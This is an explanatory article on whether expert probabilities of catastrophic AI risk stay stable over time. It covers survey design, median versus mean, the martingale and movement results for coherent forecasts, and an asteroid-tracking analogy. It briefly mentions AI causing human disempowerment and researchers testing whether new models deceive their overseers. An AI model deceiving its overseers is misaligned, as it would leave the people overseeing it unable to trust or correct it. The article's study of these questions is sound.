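# How stable are expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk over time

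## What the estimates measure and what counts as a change

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is the probability a person or group gives that artificial intelligence will cause a defined harm, on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, by a defined date. Since 2016, researchers have gathered these estimates from AI specialists using set procedures, a practice known as expert elicitation. Forecasting organisations gather them too, often from superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Prominent figures in the field also volunteer their own numbers in interviews and on social media, where people informally call them p(doom).

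In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) singled out his remark for criticism. People who quote such numbers usually want someone to act on them, and a law or a research budget can outlast the estimate behind it by years, so it matters how much the estimates change. Measuring that takes care, because two published figures can differ even when nobody has changed their mind.

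### Which event, and by when

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters made in May and June 2026, on a question that covered only deaths. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold for its 272 experts: more than a million deaths, more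 than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

| Source | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Expert median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
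| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Late 2030, business as usual | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Expert median 62% |

Saeri and colleagues count a loss just above $100 billion as catastrophic, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes it in a question about smaller harm events. Comparing the estimates of 21.5% and 2% therefore reveals very little about whether the two groups of experts disagree.

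Estimates differ as much in the period they cover as in the event they describe. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 5% whether or not the question set a hundred-year limit. They may expect most of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) remarks that some circles do not consider a 30% chance of extinction within five years an extreme position. He also uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, although many writers use it for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

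Estimates from named individuals are usually less precisely defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe. It lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as describing something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave 20% for a future that "turns out catastrophic". Neither phrase specifies a date or a number of deaths, so if either man gives a different figure next year, it will be hard to tell whether he means the same event.

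### Median and mean

Anyone who surveys hundreds of people has to summarize their answers in one or two numbers, such as the median and the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. When most people answer low and a few answer very high, the mean is higher than the median because the few high answers raise the mean without changing the median.

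*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the undated question in 2023, and that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both correctly summarize the same answers, so a journalist who switches from the median to the mean roughly triples the apparent risk.

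The mean and median also move differently. If the median is 5% and ten people in a hundred raise their estimates from 10% to 60%, the mean rises by five percentage points and the median stays the same. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to a separate question about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, with no matching shift in the median. The median can also exaggerate a change when answers come in coarse steps and the middle person moves from one step to the next.

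### Five reasons why a number differs from the last one

A revision is the difference between two estimates of the same event made by the same source at different times. Many changes reported in the news do not meet this definition, and even those that do may not reflect a change of mind.

The simplest kind of change is when the same people revise their estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after a roughly hour-long event at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people they could match across both polls, 29 raised their probability, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Nothing about AI had changed during that hour, so people had changed their minds about the same facts (or, as Kestin and Soares concede, were partly responding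 to social pressure). Most of the audience were not specialists. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their probability and two lowered it.

Two estimates may differ because different people answered. Before the talk, that audience had a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure on nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who chooses to attend such a talk. A change in respondents is harder to notice when two surveys share a name. In the survey series of Grace and colleagues, 149 people answered the undated extinction question in 2022 and 1,321 did so in 2023, so the great majority of the 2023 group had not answered it in 2022.

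Estimates can also differ because the question changed. Kestin and Soares added a condition to the researchers' wording, that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven answer ranges instead of a blank. Either change could shift the result. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about humans' "inability to control" advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, although the probability should be no higher because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could have that effect. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but anyone who took the two figures as successive estimates of one risk would conclude that it had doubled. The same paper cites a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude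 depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

An estimate with a fixed end date can also fall as that date approaches, even if the forecaster's view of the yearly danger stays the same. Suppose she believes that the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is 0.1% and will stay there. At the end of 2026, her probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.999⁷⁴, or about 7.1%. At the end of 2050, if no catastrophe has happened, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. With a rolling horizon, such as "within the next decade", the years covered change each time someone repeats the estimate, so two such estimates are about different events. Deadlines can also be misreported. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's 10% estimate for "within the next decade", written in 2026,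 but a few lines later gives the date as 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the earlier date more than doubles the yearly danger implied by the same 10%.

Finally, the danger itself can change as developers build more capable systems or adopt safeguards, or as governments intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. Their medians for 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two speeds equally likely would have an overall estimate of 6%. If progress then proved rapid, her estimate would rise to 10%, even though she had not changed her mind about what either speed would bring. Estimates also depend on what people do about the risks. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm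 under business as usual, but put only five above 10% in a scenario with practical countermeasures.

In practice, this last kind of change overlaps with learning. A coherent forecaster has already counted the developments she thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood, so a new safeguard should lower her estimate by less than its full effect on the risk. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an estimate should fall when a safeguard works, and the forecaster should not be faulted for that.

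### Disagreement is not instability

Disagreement is how much experts' estimates differ at one time, and instability is how much those estimates change over time. Either can occur without the other, so a hundredfold difference between experts does not imply that their estimates will change.

Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about risk but changed their views little. Hadshar, writing with the organisers, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Clearer definitions would not have fully resolved the disagreement either.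 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

A group estimate can also stay steady while individual experts' estimates change a great deal, which is harder to spot. The example below shows five imaginary experts answering the same question in two successive years.

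| Expert | Year 1 | Year 2 | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 20% | +19 |
| Ben | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Chen | 5% | 40% | +35 |
| Dora | 20% | 2% | −18 |
| Emil | 40% | 1% | −39 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Mean | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0 |

Everyone's estimate changed, by 22.8 points on average, and Emil went from the most worried to the least. But the median, the mean and the full list of answers without names are the same in both years, so no analysis of anonymous results could detect these changes.

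A milder version of this may have occurred in a survey about when AI will arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared a new sample of machine learning researchers, surveyed in 2019, with those who had answered in 2016. The year by which the group gave human-level AI a 50% chance hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the original respondents, and among the 49 whose answers they could match, the year moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant, and the new sample had answered under a slightly different definition. The matched answers therefore only hint at a change, but comparing the two samples alone would not have suggested one.

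How the answers were gathered therefore determines what they can show about stability. A survey that draws new respondents each time can show whether a profession's overall opinion has changed, but not how much individual members have changed their minds. A matched panel, in which the same people answer the same question more than once, shows individual revisions directly, provided that those who drop out resemble those who stay. In a Delphi study, the method Saeri and colleagues used, experts go through several anonymous rounds in which they see one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. This shows how much estimates change in response to argument over a short period, but little about how they will change in response to events. Matched panels are the most useful of these methods and the slowest to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters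 Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time its panel returned to a question from its opening round in the summer of 2025.

### A rate and a single event

Some of the best evidence on how risk estimates change comes from natural hazards, but it must be adapted before it applies to AI. If geologists find traces of 20 large earthquakes on a fault over 4,000 years, they can estimate a rate of one every 200 years, and another decade without one will barely change that estimate. The estimate becomes more stable as geologists count more earthquakes. An AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction can happen at most once, so there is no count from which to estimate a rate. A probability for it expresses how strongly someone expects it, given arguments, analogies and what AI systems have done so far.

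Shendruk dismisses the numbers altogether for this reason. Rain forecasters have physics and centuries of records, she argues, and aviation has a hundred years of safety data, whereas p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Some people who give such numbers partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, recently gave 10–20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him calling such estimates a wild guess and a gut feeling. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

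Shendruk is right about the missing record, but the objection proves less than Shendruk wants. Tomorrow's rain is also a single event, but a weather forecaster has thousands of earlier forecasts, which we can check to see whether it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of such resolved cases as a central weakness of forecasting advanced AI. This is a reason to trust any particular figure less, but people still have to decide how seriously to take the possibility, and if they refuse to state a probability, nobody can inspect their judgement.

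When an estimated earthquake rate holds steady as more earthquakes are recorded, that is evidence that the rate is about right. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a stable risk estimate is harder to interpret. Someone whose p(doom) has stayed at 10% for five years may have seen evidence that happened to balance out, or may equally not have thought about it in that time.

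## How much a coherent probability should move

Probability theory limits how a coherent forecaster's estimate of catastrophic AI risk can change, though it cannot determine the right estimate. A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability and if, when she learns something, she adopts the probability she had already assigned conditional on learning it. Nobody does this perfectly, but the ideal gives a baseline for judging how much revision is normal.

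### Why revisions average zero

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in an essay on AI risk written in the months after GPT-4 came out. A forecaster is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it is not. Her probability today must be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. When GPT-6 arrives, her estimate will either rise by 8 points or fall by 32. The rise is four times as likely as the fall and a quarter of the size, so her expected change is zero.

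The same is true of any evidence. Let p be her probability of a catastrophe now and q her probability after the next piece of evidence. She does not know q yet, because it depends on what she sees. To find the expected value of q, she multiplies the probability of each thing she might see by the probability of catastrophe given that she sees it, then adds up the products. Each product is the probability that she sees that thing and the catastrophe happens, so the sum is the total probability of catastrophe, which is p. This result, the law of total expectation, holds again at every later step, so her probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

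A forecaster who breaks this rule will agree to bets that she expects to regret. Suppose she says today that a scary smart GPT-6 would put her at only 20%. She should then be willing to promise that, if the model turns out that way, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, since she expects to value it at $20. But if seeing the model actually takes her to 50%, she has to part with a ticket worth $50 to her for $30. (Collecting on such a ticket would be difficult, a problem Carlsmith sets aside.)

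The rule applies to probabilities but not to every scale used to plot them. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a discussion of a forecasting website, shows that it fails for log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out very small and very large probabilities. In the GPT-6 example, the log-odds are −0.32 today and will average −0.44 afterwards. Averaging revisions in log-odds can therefore show a drift that looks like bias, even when the forecaster is perfectly coherent.

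### Movement and uncertainty

Revisions that average zero can still be small or large. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a simple rule for how large they should be. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the forecaster knows the answer. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

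The proof starts with a single step, in which a probability goes from p to q. The movement is (q − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, so only q is uncertain, and its expected value is p. The expected difference is therefore zero. This holds for every step, so it also holds for the sum of any number of steps.

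Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts with a probability of 1/4, so her initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
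| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Average | | 3/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, though no single row has that value. The average would be the same if she learned the answer another way, such as through hints from a friend who saw both coins. This result depends on squaring the changes. If movement were the sum of their absolute sizes instead, a coherent forecaster could accumulate any amount of it by taking enough tiny steps.

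If someone puts catastrophic AI risk at 10%, the expected movement in her estimate between now and the day she learns the answer is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she learns it all at once, she has a 90% chance of dropping from 10% to zero, a movement of 0.1² = 0.01, and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.9² = 0.81. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.09, and nine-tenths of it comes from the jump to 100%.

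Now suppose she expects a tenth of her uncertainty to go in the coming year. Her expected squared change over that year is 0.009, and its square root, the root-mean-square change, is about 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as her 10% estimate. She could still move much less than that in most years. For example, she could slip to 7.8% in 19 years out of 20 and rise to 51% in the remaining one. She could also go up or down by 9.5 points with equal chances, but a fall of that size would leave her at 0.5%, so she would need to see an even chance that the year's evidence will all but rule out a catastrophe. Unless she expects reassurance that strong, most of the 9.5 points must come from a small chance of a large rise.

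### Large rises are rare

Coherence also limits how likely an estimate is to ever rise to a given level. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, the chance that her estimate ever reaches a higher level x is at most p/x. This is because the event must happen in at least a fraction x of the cases where her estimate reaches x. The chance of reaching x, multiplied by x, therefore cannot exceed p, the overall chance of the event. For example, an estimate that starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%.

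Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, prove this formally and show that the chance is exactly p/x if the probability changes without jumps. They also work out how often an estimate reaches x when the event never happens. Of a hundred estimates that start at 10% and change without jumps, twenty reach 50% on average, and the event happens in ten of those twenty. The other ten are false alarms, which make up one in nine of the ninety cases where the event never happens.

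| Level | Highest chance that a 10% estimate ever reaches it | Highest chance if the event never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.2% |

An estimate that climbs from 10% to 50% before the danger passes is therefore unusual but no proof of panic.

The limit on falls is much looser. If the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10%, the probability of no catastrophe is 90%, and by the same reasoning its chance of ever reaching 95% can be as high as 90/95, or about 95%. A 10% estimate can therefore be almost certain to halve at some point, but its chance of ever doubling is at most 50%. The limits differ because the estimate can fall by only 10 points but rise by up to 90, so a small chance of a large rise can balance a likely fall of 5 points.

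Carlsmith applies the limit to people who give very low numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he questions whether estimating it makes sense. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit applies equally to pessimists. A forecaster who puts the probability of doom at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that she will ever come down to 99%. Probably few people who give such extreme figures would accept those odds on their own future opinions.

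### Passing deadlines and predictable drift

Because small falls can be so common, a coherent estimate may drift in a predictable direction. The clearest case is an approaching deadline, which lowers an estimate even if the hazard rate stays constant. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is then 0.9, so at a constant hazard rate the chance of none in any five of those years is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949. If five years pass without a catastrophe and she has learned nothing else, her estimate for the remaining five is 5.1%.

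She could have predicted nearly all of this. In the first year she is almost 99% sure that her estimate will drop slightly, to 9.05%. It remains a martingale because about one year in 95 brings the catastrophe and takes her to 100%, and 0.9895 × 9.05% + 0.0105 × 100% = 10%. If the whole decade passes quietly and she revises once a year, her total movement is about 0.001, a ninetieth of the 0.09 she expected at the start. The rest was in the outcome that did not occur. (When the catastrophe is extinction, nobody remains to record the jump, so every history that anyone can read shows only the decline.)

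Coherent forecasters can drift like this, though many people believe they cannot. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a test of reasoning in language models, correctly states that the expected later belief equals the present one, but wrongly concludes that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the starting belief. Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a stronger version of this claim from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a better Bayesian watches others move slowly towards views he reached years before, while his own beliefs follow a random walk.

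Lewis replies that coherence requires only that the average expected change in a probability be zero. The direction of most changes can still be predictable if there are many small changes one way and a few large ones the other way. Deadlines are one cause of this pattern, and a more general cause is any starting estimate other than 50%. Lewis imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election several months before the French vote of 2022. If Macron is more likely to win than lose, the next piece of news is also more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, so the average change is zero if good news is twice as likely. Several good reports in a row would raise the estimate steadily, and someone looking back might accuse the forecaster of updating too slowly.

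Jumping ahead to where the estimate seems to be going makes forecasts worse. Lewis compares a well-calibrated crowd that gives 90% on each of ten questions with a forecaster who gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine, the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster, who therefore appears more perceptive. Yet under the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, the bold forecaster gets 0.196 and the crowd 0.180, because the extra error on the one miss is larger than the reduction in error on the nine hits. So if other people's estimates fall year after year towards a sceptic's 1%, or rise towards a pessimist's 90%, that is weak evidence of the sceptic's or pessimist's skill. Telling a good forecaster from an overconfident one requires a score over many settled questions.

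An estimate can also be likely to rise even when the event will probably not happen. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and she knows that if there is none, she will see a sign after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is 8% now, and she is 80% sure that it will rise to 10% after a mile, when she finds no sign. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within decades, but thinks it will most likely turn out safe, is in the same position. She should grow more worried as the technology arrives on schedule, and less worried only later, if all goes well. An estimate of this kind may rise even though the time left before its deadline is shrinking, which by itself would lower it.

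### Expecting to be more worried later

The boat passenger can foresee a rise of two points in her probability. If her estimate jumps to 50% after she passes the spot, she has made a mistake somewhere, because she saw only what she thought she would probably see. Carlsmith believes many people make the same mistake about AI. They expect AI to improve a great deal but give a low estimate of the danger. Then a new model impresses them and their estimate jumps, even though they had predicted what the model would do. He advises people to work out how worried they would be after seeing each kind of system they might see, weight those levels of worry by how likely each system is, and be that worried now.

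He thinks people know in the abstract that powerful systems are coming but do not feel it until they see one. In the GPT-6 example, such a forecaster might say that seeing a scary smart model would raise her probability to 20%, and give 18% overall. If seeing one would really raise it to 50%, she should have said 42%. The same arithmetic applies to people who are waiting for respectable opinion to shift. Suppose someone would go to 1% on reading a paper about the danger in *Nature*, and thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next ten years. That possibility alone contributes 0.1% to her current probability, so it would be inconsistent for her to stay below that in the meantime.

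Carlsmith's own estimates didn't match how frightened he expected to be once advanced AI existed. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built, or a 92% chance of avoiding one. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than those odds would justify. He more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe soon afterwards.

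The argument depends on the later judgement being the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she is right not to raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts this but says that he trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen more. That is reasonable if the extra worry comes from information, but less so if it comes from alarm. Someone whose estimate is 18% today but who expects it to be 50% later is being inconsistent. She can fix this by raising today's estimate or by deciding that the later one would be an overreaction, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. Carlsmith adds that anyone who would treat future fear as a reason to worry now must also treat future calm as a reason for reassurance.

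### How often to change by one point

The 0.09 of expected movement can come in many small revisions or a few big ones. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that small ones should be common. He models the estimate as a random walk that goes up or down by one percentage point at a time until it hits 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001 of movement, so a walk starting from 50%, where the total expected movement is 0.25, takes 2,500 steps on average. If evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week.

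From 10%, the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.0001 = 900 steps, or between one and two a week over ten years. The typical walk is much shorter. Half end within about 220 steps, most of them at zero, but a minority last for thousands of steps and pull the average up. A reply to Kwa gives the example of a walk starting at 1%, where the average is 99 steps but there is a 50% chance that the first step ends the walk at zero.

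The size of the steps matters even more. With changes of 10 points instead of one, a 10% estimate needs only nine steps on average. Another part of the same reply describes the most extreme case, in which no evidence arrives until the catastrophe happens or the deadline passes. A 10% estimate over ten years then falls by about 0.02 points in each week without a catastrophe. Only the catastrophe itself would change the estimate by more than one point in a week, so the expected number of such changes is 0.1. The model with one-point steps is also coherent and starts at 10%, but it predicts 900 one-point changes.

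Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how evidence about AI arrives. Kwa thinks it arrives fairly steadily. A company publishes a new model's test results, people try the model a few weeks later, others find ways to get more out of it, and researchers then spend months checking whether it deceives its overseers. He grants that some weeks bring much more evidence than others, but points out that news about companies is also uneven, and share prices still often move by 1% in a week. One commenter objects that most of the risk may lie in dangers nobody has thought of, and that weekly news has no bearing on those.

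Kwa and his main critic eventually wrote in a joint statement that frequent one-point changes are consistent with rational updating under reasonable assumptions. Even if occasional 10-point shocks account for up to half of the movement, they wrote, the estimate should still move by at least a point in many weeks. They thought it unrealistic that a sufficiently capable forecaster would have no early evidence at all, though the critic remained unsure whether most people should revise weekly. Neither recommended trying to make such changes deliberately, because fixating on individual news stories is a bad way to think about the question.

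### What one person's history can prove

One forecaster's history is rarely long enough for these results to show that their estimates moved too much. If a forecaster starts at 10%, movement should average 0.09. Because movement is never negative, it can exceed 1.8, twenty times that average, at most one time in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin tighten that cutoff to 1.64, which a forecaster would exceed only by moving between 10% and 50% eleven times. These cutoffs are cautious because they allow for the worst possible pattern of evidence, but nearly everyone who has published only a handful of estimates would fall below even a much lower one.

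Too little movement is even harder to prove. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, with a small chance of one each day and a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without any. If he makes none, a coherent observer's probability that he wins rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that total movement, the sum of their squares, is close to zero.

Testing whether forecasts move too much takes many questions with known answers. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a rule of thumb for their main test that requires at least 34 resolved questions if all of them start at 10%. They had hundreds of geopolitical questions and found that forecasters moved about 20% more than they should have. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner used live win probabilities from the broadcaster ESPN for thousands of American sports matches. Even with perfect forecasts, the eventual loser should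 reach a 90% chance of winning at some point in about one match in nine, provided neither side starts above 90%. The football figures fitted this pattern well. In basketball, the losing sides peaked too high too often, which could reflect overreaction or flaws in the published data.

Statisticians have argued about whether a single series of forecasts can be tested at all. Readers of Gelman (2020), *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues*, debated this over his model of that year's American presidential election. Some argued that a probability is a martingale only relative to the forecaster's own model and information, so an outsider who knows more can predict the forecaster's revisions without showing that the forecaster is incoherent. Others replied that if a forecast jumps between 1% and 99% every few days, something is wrong with the model.

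In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2023) proves that any sequence of forecasts could have come from some coherent set of beliefs, as long as no forecast gives a possible outcome zero probability. Coherence alone therefore never strictly rules out such a sequence. An opponent can still test the forecasts by betting against the forecaster at her stated odds, starting with a small sum and never risking more than that. If the sum grows many times over, her forecasts fit the world badly, but this test takes a long run of bets. Augenblick and Rabin also note that a forecaster who overlooks half the evidence will still satisfy their equation if she handles the other half correctly.

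Mood makes real histories of estimates harder to interpret. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how AI could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds far-fetched. Grace explains such swings by noting that a person can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time. Whatever the cause, random variation adds to movement without reducing uncertainty. If someone reports a number every month for ten years, and each report differs from her considered view by a random error of about three percentage points, the errors alone add roughly 0.22 to her movement, more than twice the 0.09 she should expect from learning the answer.

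People also change their estimates by thinking, without any new evidence, as many in the Harvard audience did after an hour of argument. A perfectly coherent forecaster would never need to, because she would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Vovk cites the philosophers Ian Hacking, who objected in 1967 that the standard rule for updating ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, and David Lewis, who held that a conceptual discovery can be a good reason to revise. Much of the debate about AI risk consists of real or claimed discoveries of this kind, such as a new way the technology could go wrong or a flaw in an old argument.

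For this reason Carlsmith warns against holding people to their earlier numbers too strictly. He imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and then, on reflection, one in 10⁴⁰. By the p/x limit, she should have given less than one chance in a billion to a revision that large, yet she made it just by thinking about the number for a second longer. By the same limit, Carlsmith should have given less than an even chance in 2021 to his own 5% ever doubling. He allows that he may have met enough worrying evidence in between, or that he was simply wrong the first time, in which case he should have said "oops" and taken the better number. The expected movement of 0.09 for a 10% estimate doesn't include such corrections, so a forecaster who is still working out what she thinks should expect to revise by more.

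## Asteroid impact odds: revision as measurements accumulate

Astronomers who track asteroids behave almost like coherent forecasters. They calculate the chance of an impact by an agreed procedure, recalculate it when new observations arrive, and often learn within weeks whether the asteroid will hit. Even when they do this properly, the probability can change greatly. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 reached 3.1%, then fell to 0.004% six days later.

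### From observations to odds

Astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit from measurements of its position against the background stars at known times. Every measurement is slightly wrong, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. According to *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010), monitoring systems take a large sample of the orbits that fit, follow each one forward, and calculate the probability that the true orbit is one of those that end in a collision. For an asteroid that seemed to threaten Mars, *Asteroid 2007 WD5 will not impact Mars on January 30!* (2008) reports three collisions among 10,000 sampled orbits, a probability of 0.03%.

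After a few weeks, astronomers usually know an asteroid's path better than its timing, so its possible positions on the critical date form a long thin strip. If the strip is a million kilometres long and includes Earth, which is 12,756 km wide, the odds of a hit are about 1.3%, assuming every position is equally likely. Better observations then rule out half the strip. There is an even chance that Earth was in that half, in which case the odds drop to zero. Otherwise they double to 2.6%. The average is still 1.3%, as the martingale property requires. Each further halving either doubles the odds again or drops them to zero, and they reach 100% for only about one such asteroid in 78.

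Real measurement errors look more like a bell curve than a flat strip, so the odds rise more smoothly. The table below shows the odds for an imaginary asteroid whose most likely position stays 100,000 km from the centre of Earth while the uncertainty shrinks.

| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Odds of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 500,000 km | 1.0% |
| 200,000 km | 2.2% |
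| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

In every row, the best estimate has the asteroid missing Earth comfortably, yet the odds of impact rise sixfold before they fall sharply. At first, Earth is well inside the range of possible positions, so reducing the uncertainty packs those positions more densely around it. The odds peak when the standard deviation equals the distance of the estimated miss. After that, Earth is in the tail of the distribution, and each improvement in the measurements removes most of the remaining risk.

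### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a survey telescope in Chile, two days after it passed Earth. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to cause severe local damage if it hit Earth. The table lists the odds of an impact on 22 December 2032, by date of estimate. The figures come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review of the episode for NASA, and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

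| Date of estimate | Odds of hitting Earth | Odds of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 28 January | 1.2% | |
| Early February | 1.9% | |
| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |

The astronomers expected the rise. Around 12 January, Davide Farnocchia, who computes orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, forecast a 70% chance that the odds of impact would pass 1%. A 70% chance of reaching at least 1% implies current odds of at least 0.7%, but NASA's figure on 21 January was 0.55%. Either the odds had fallen in the meantime or the forecast was a little too confident.

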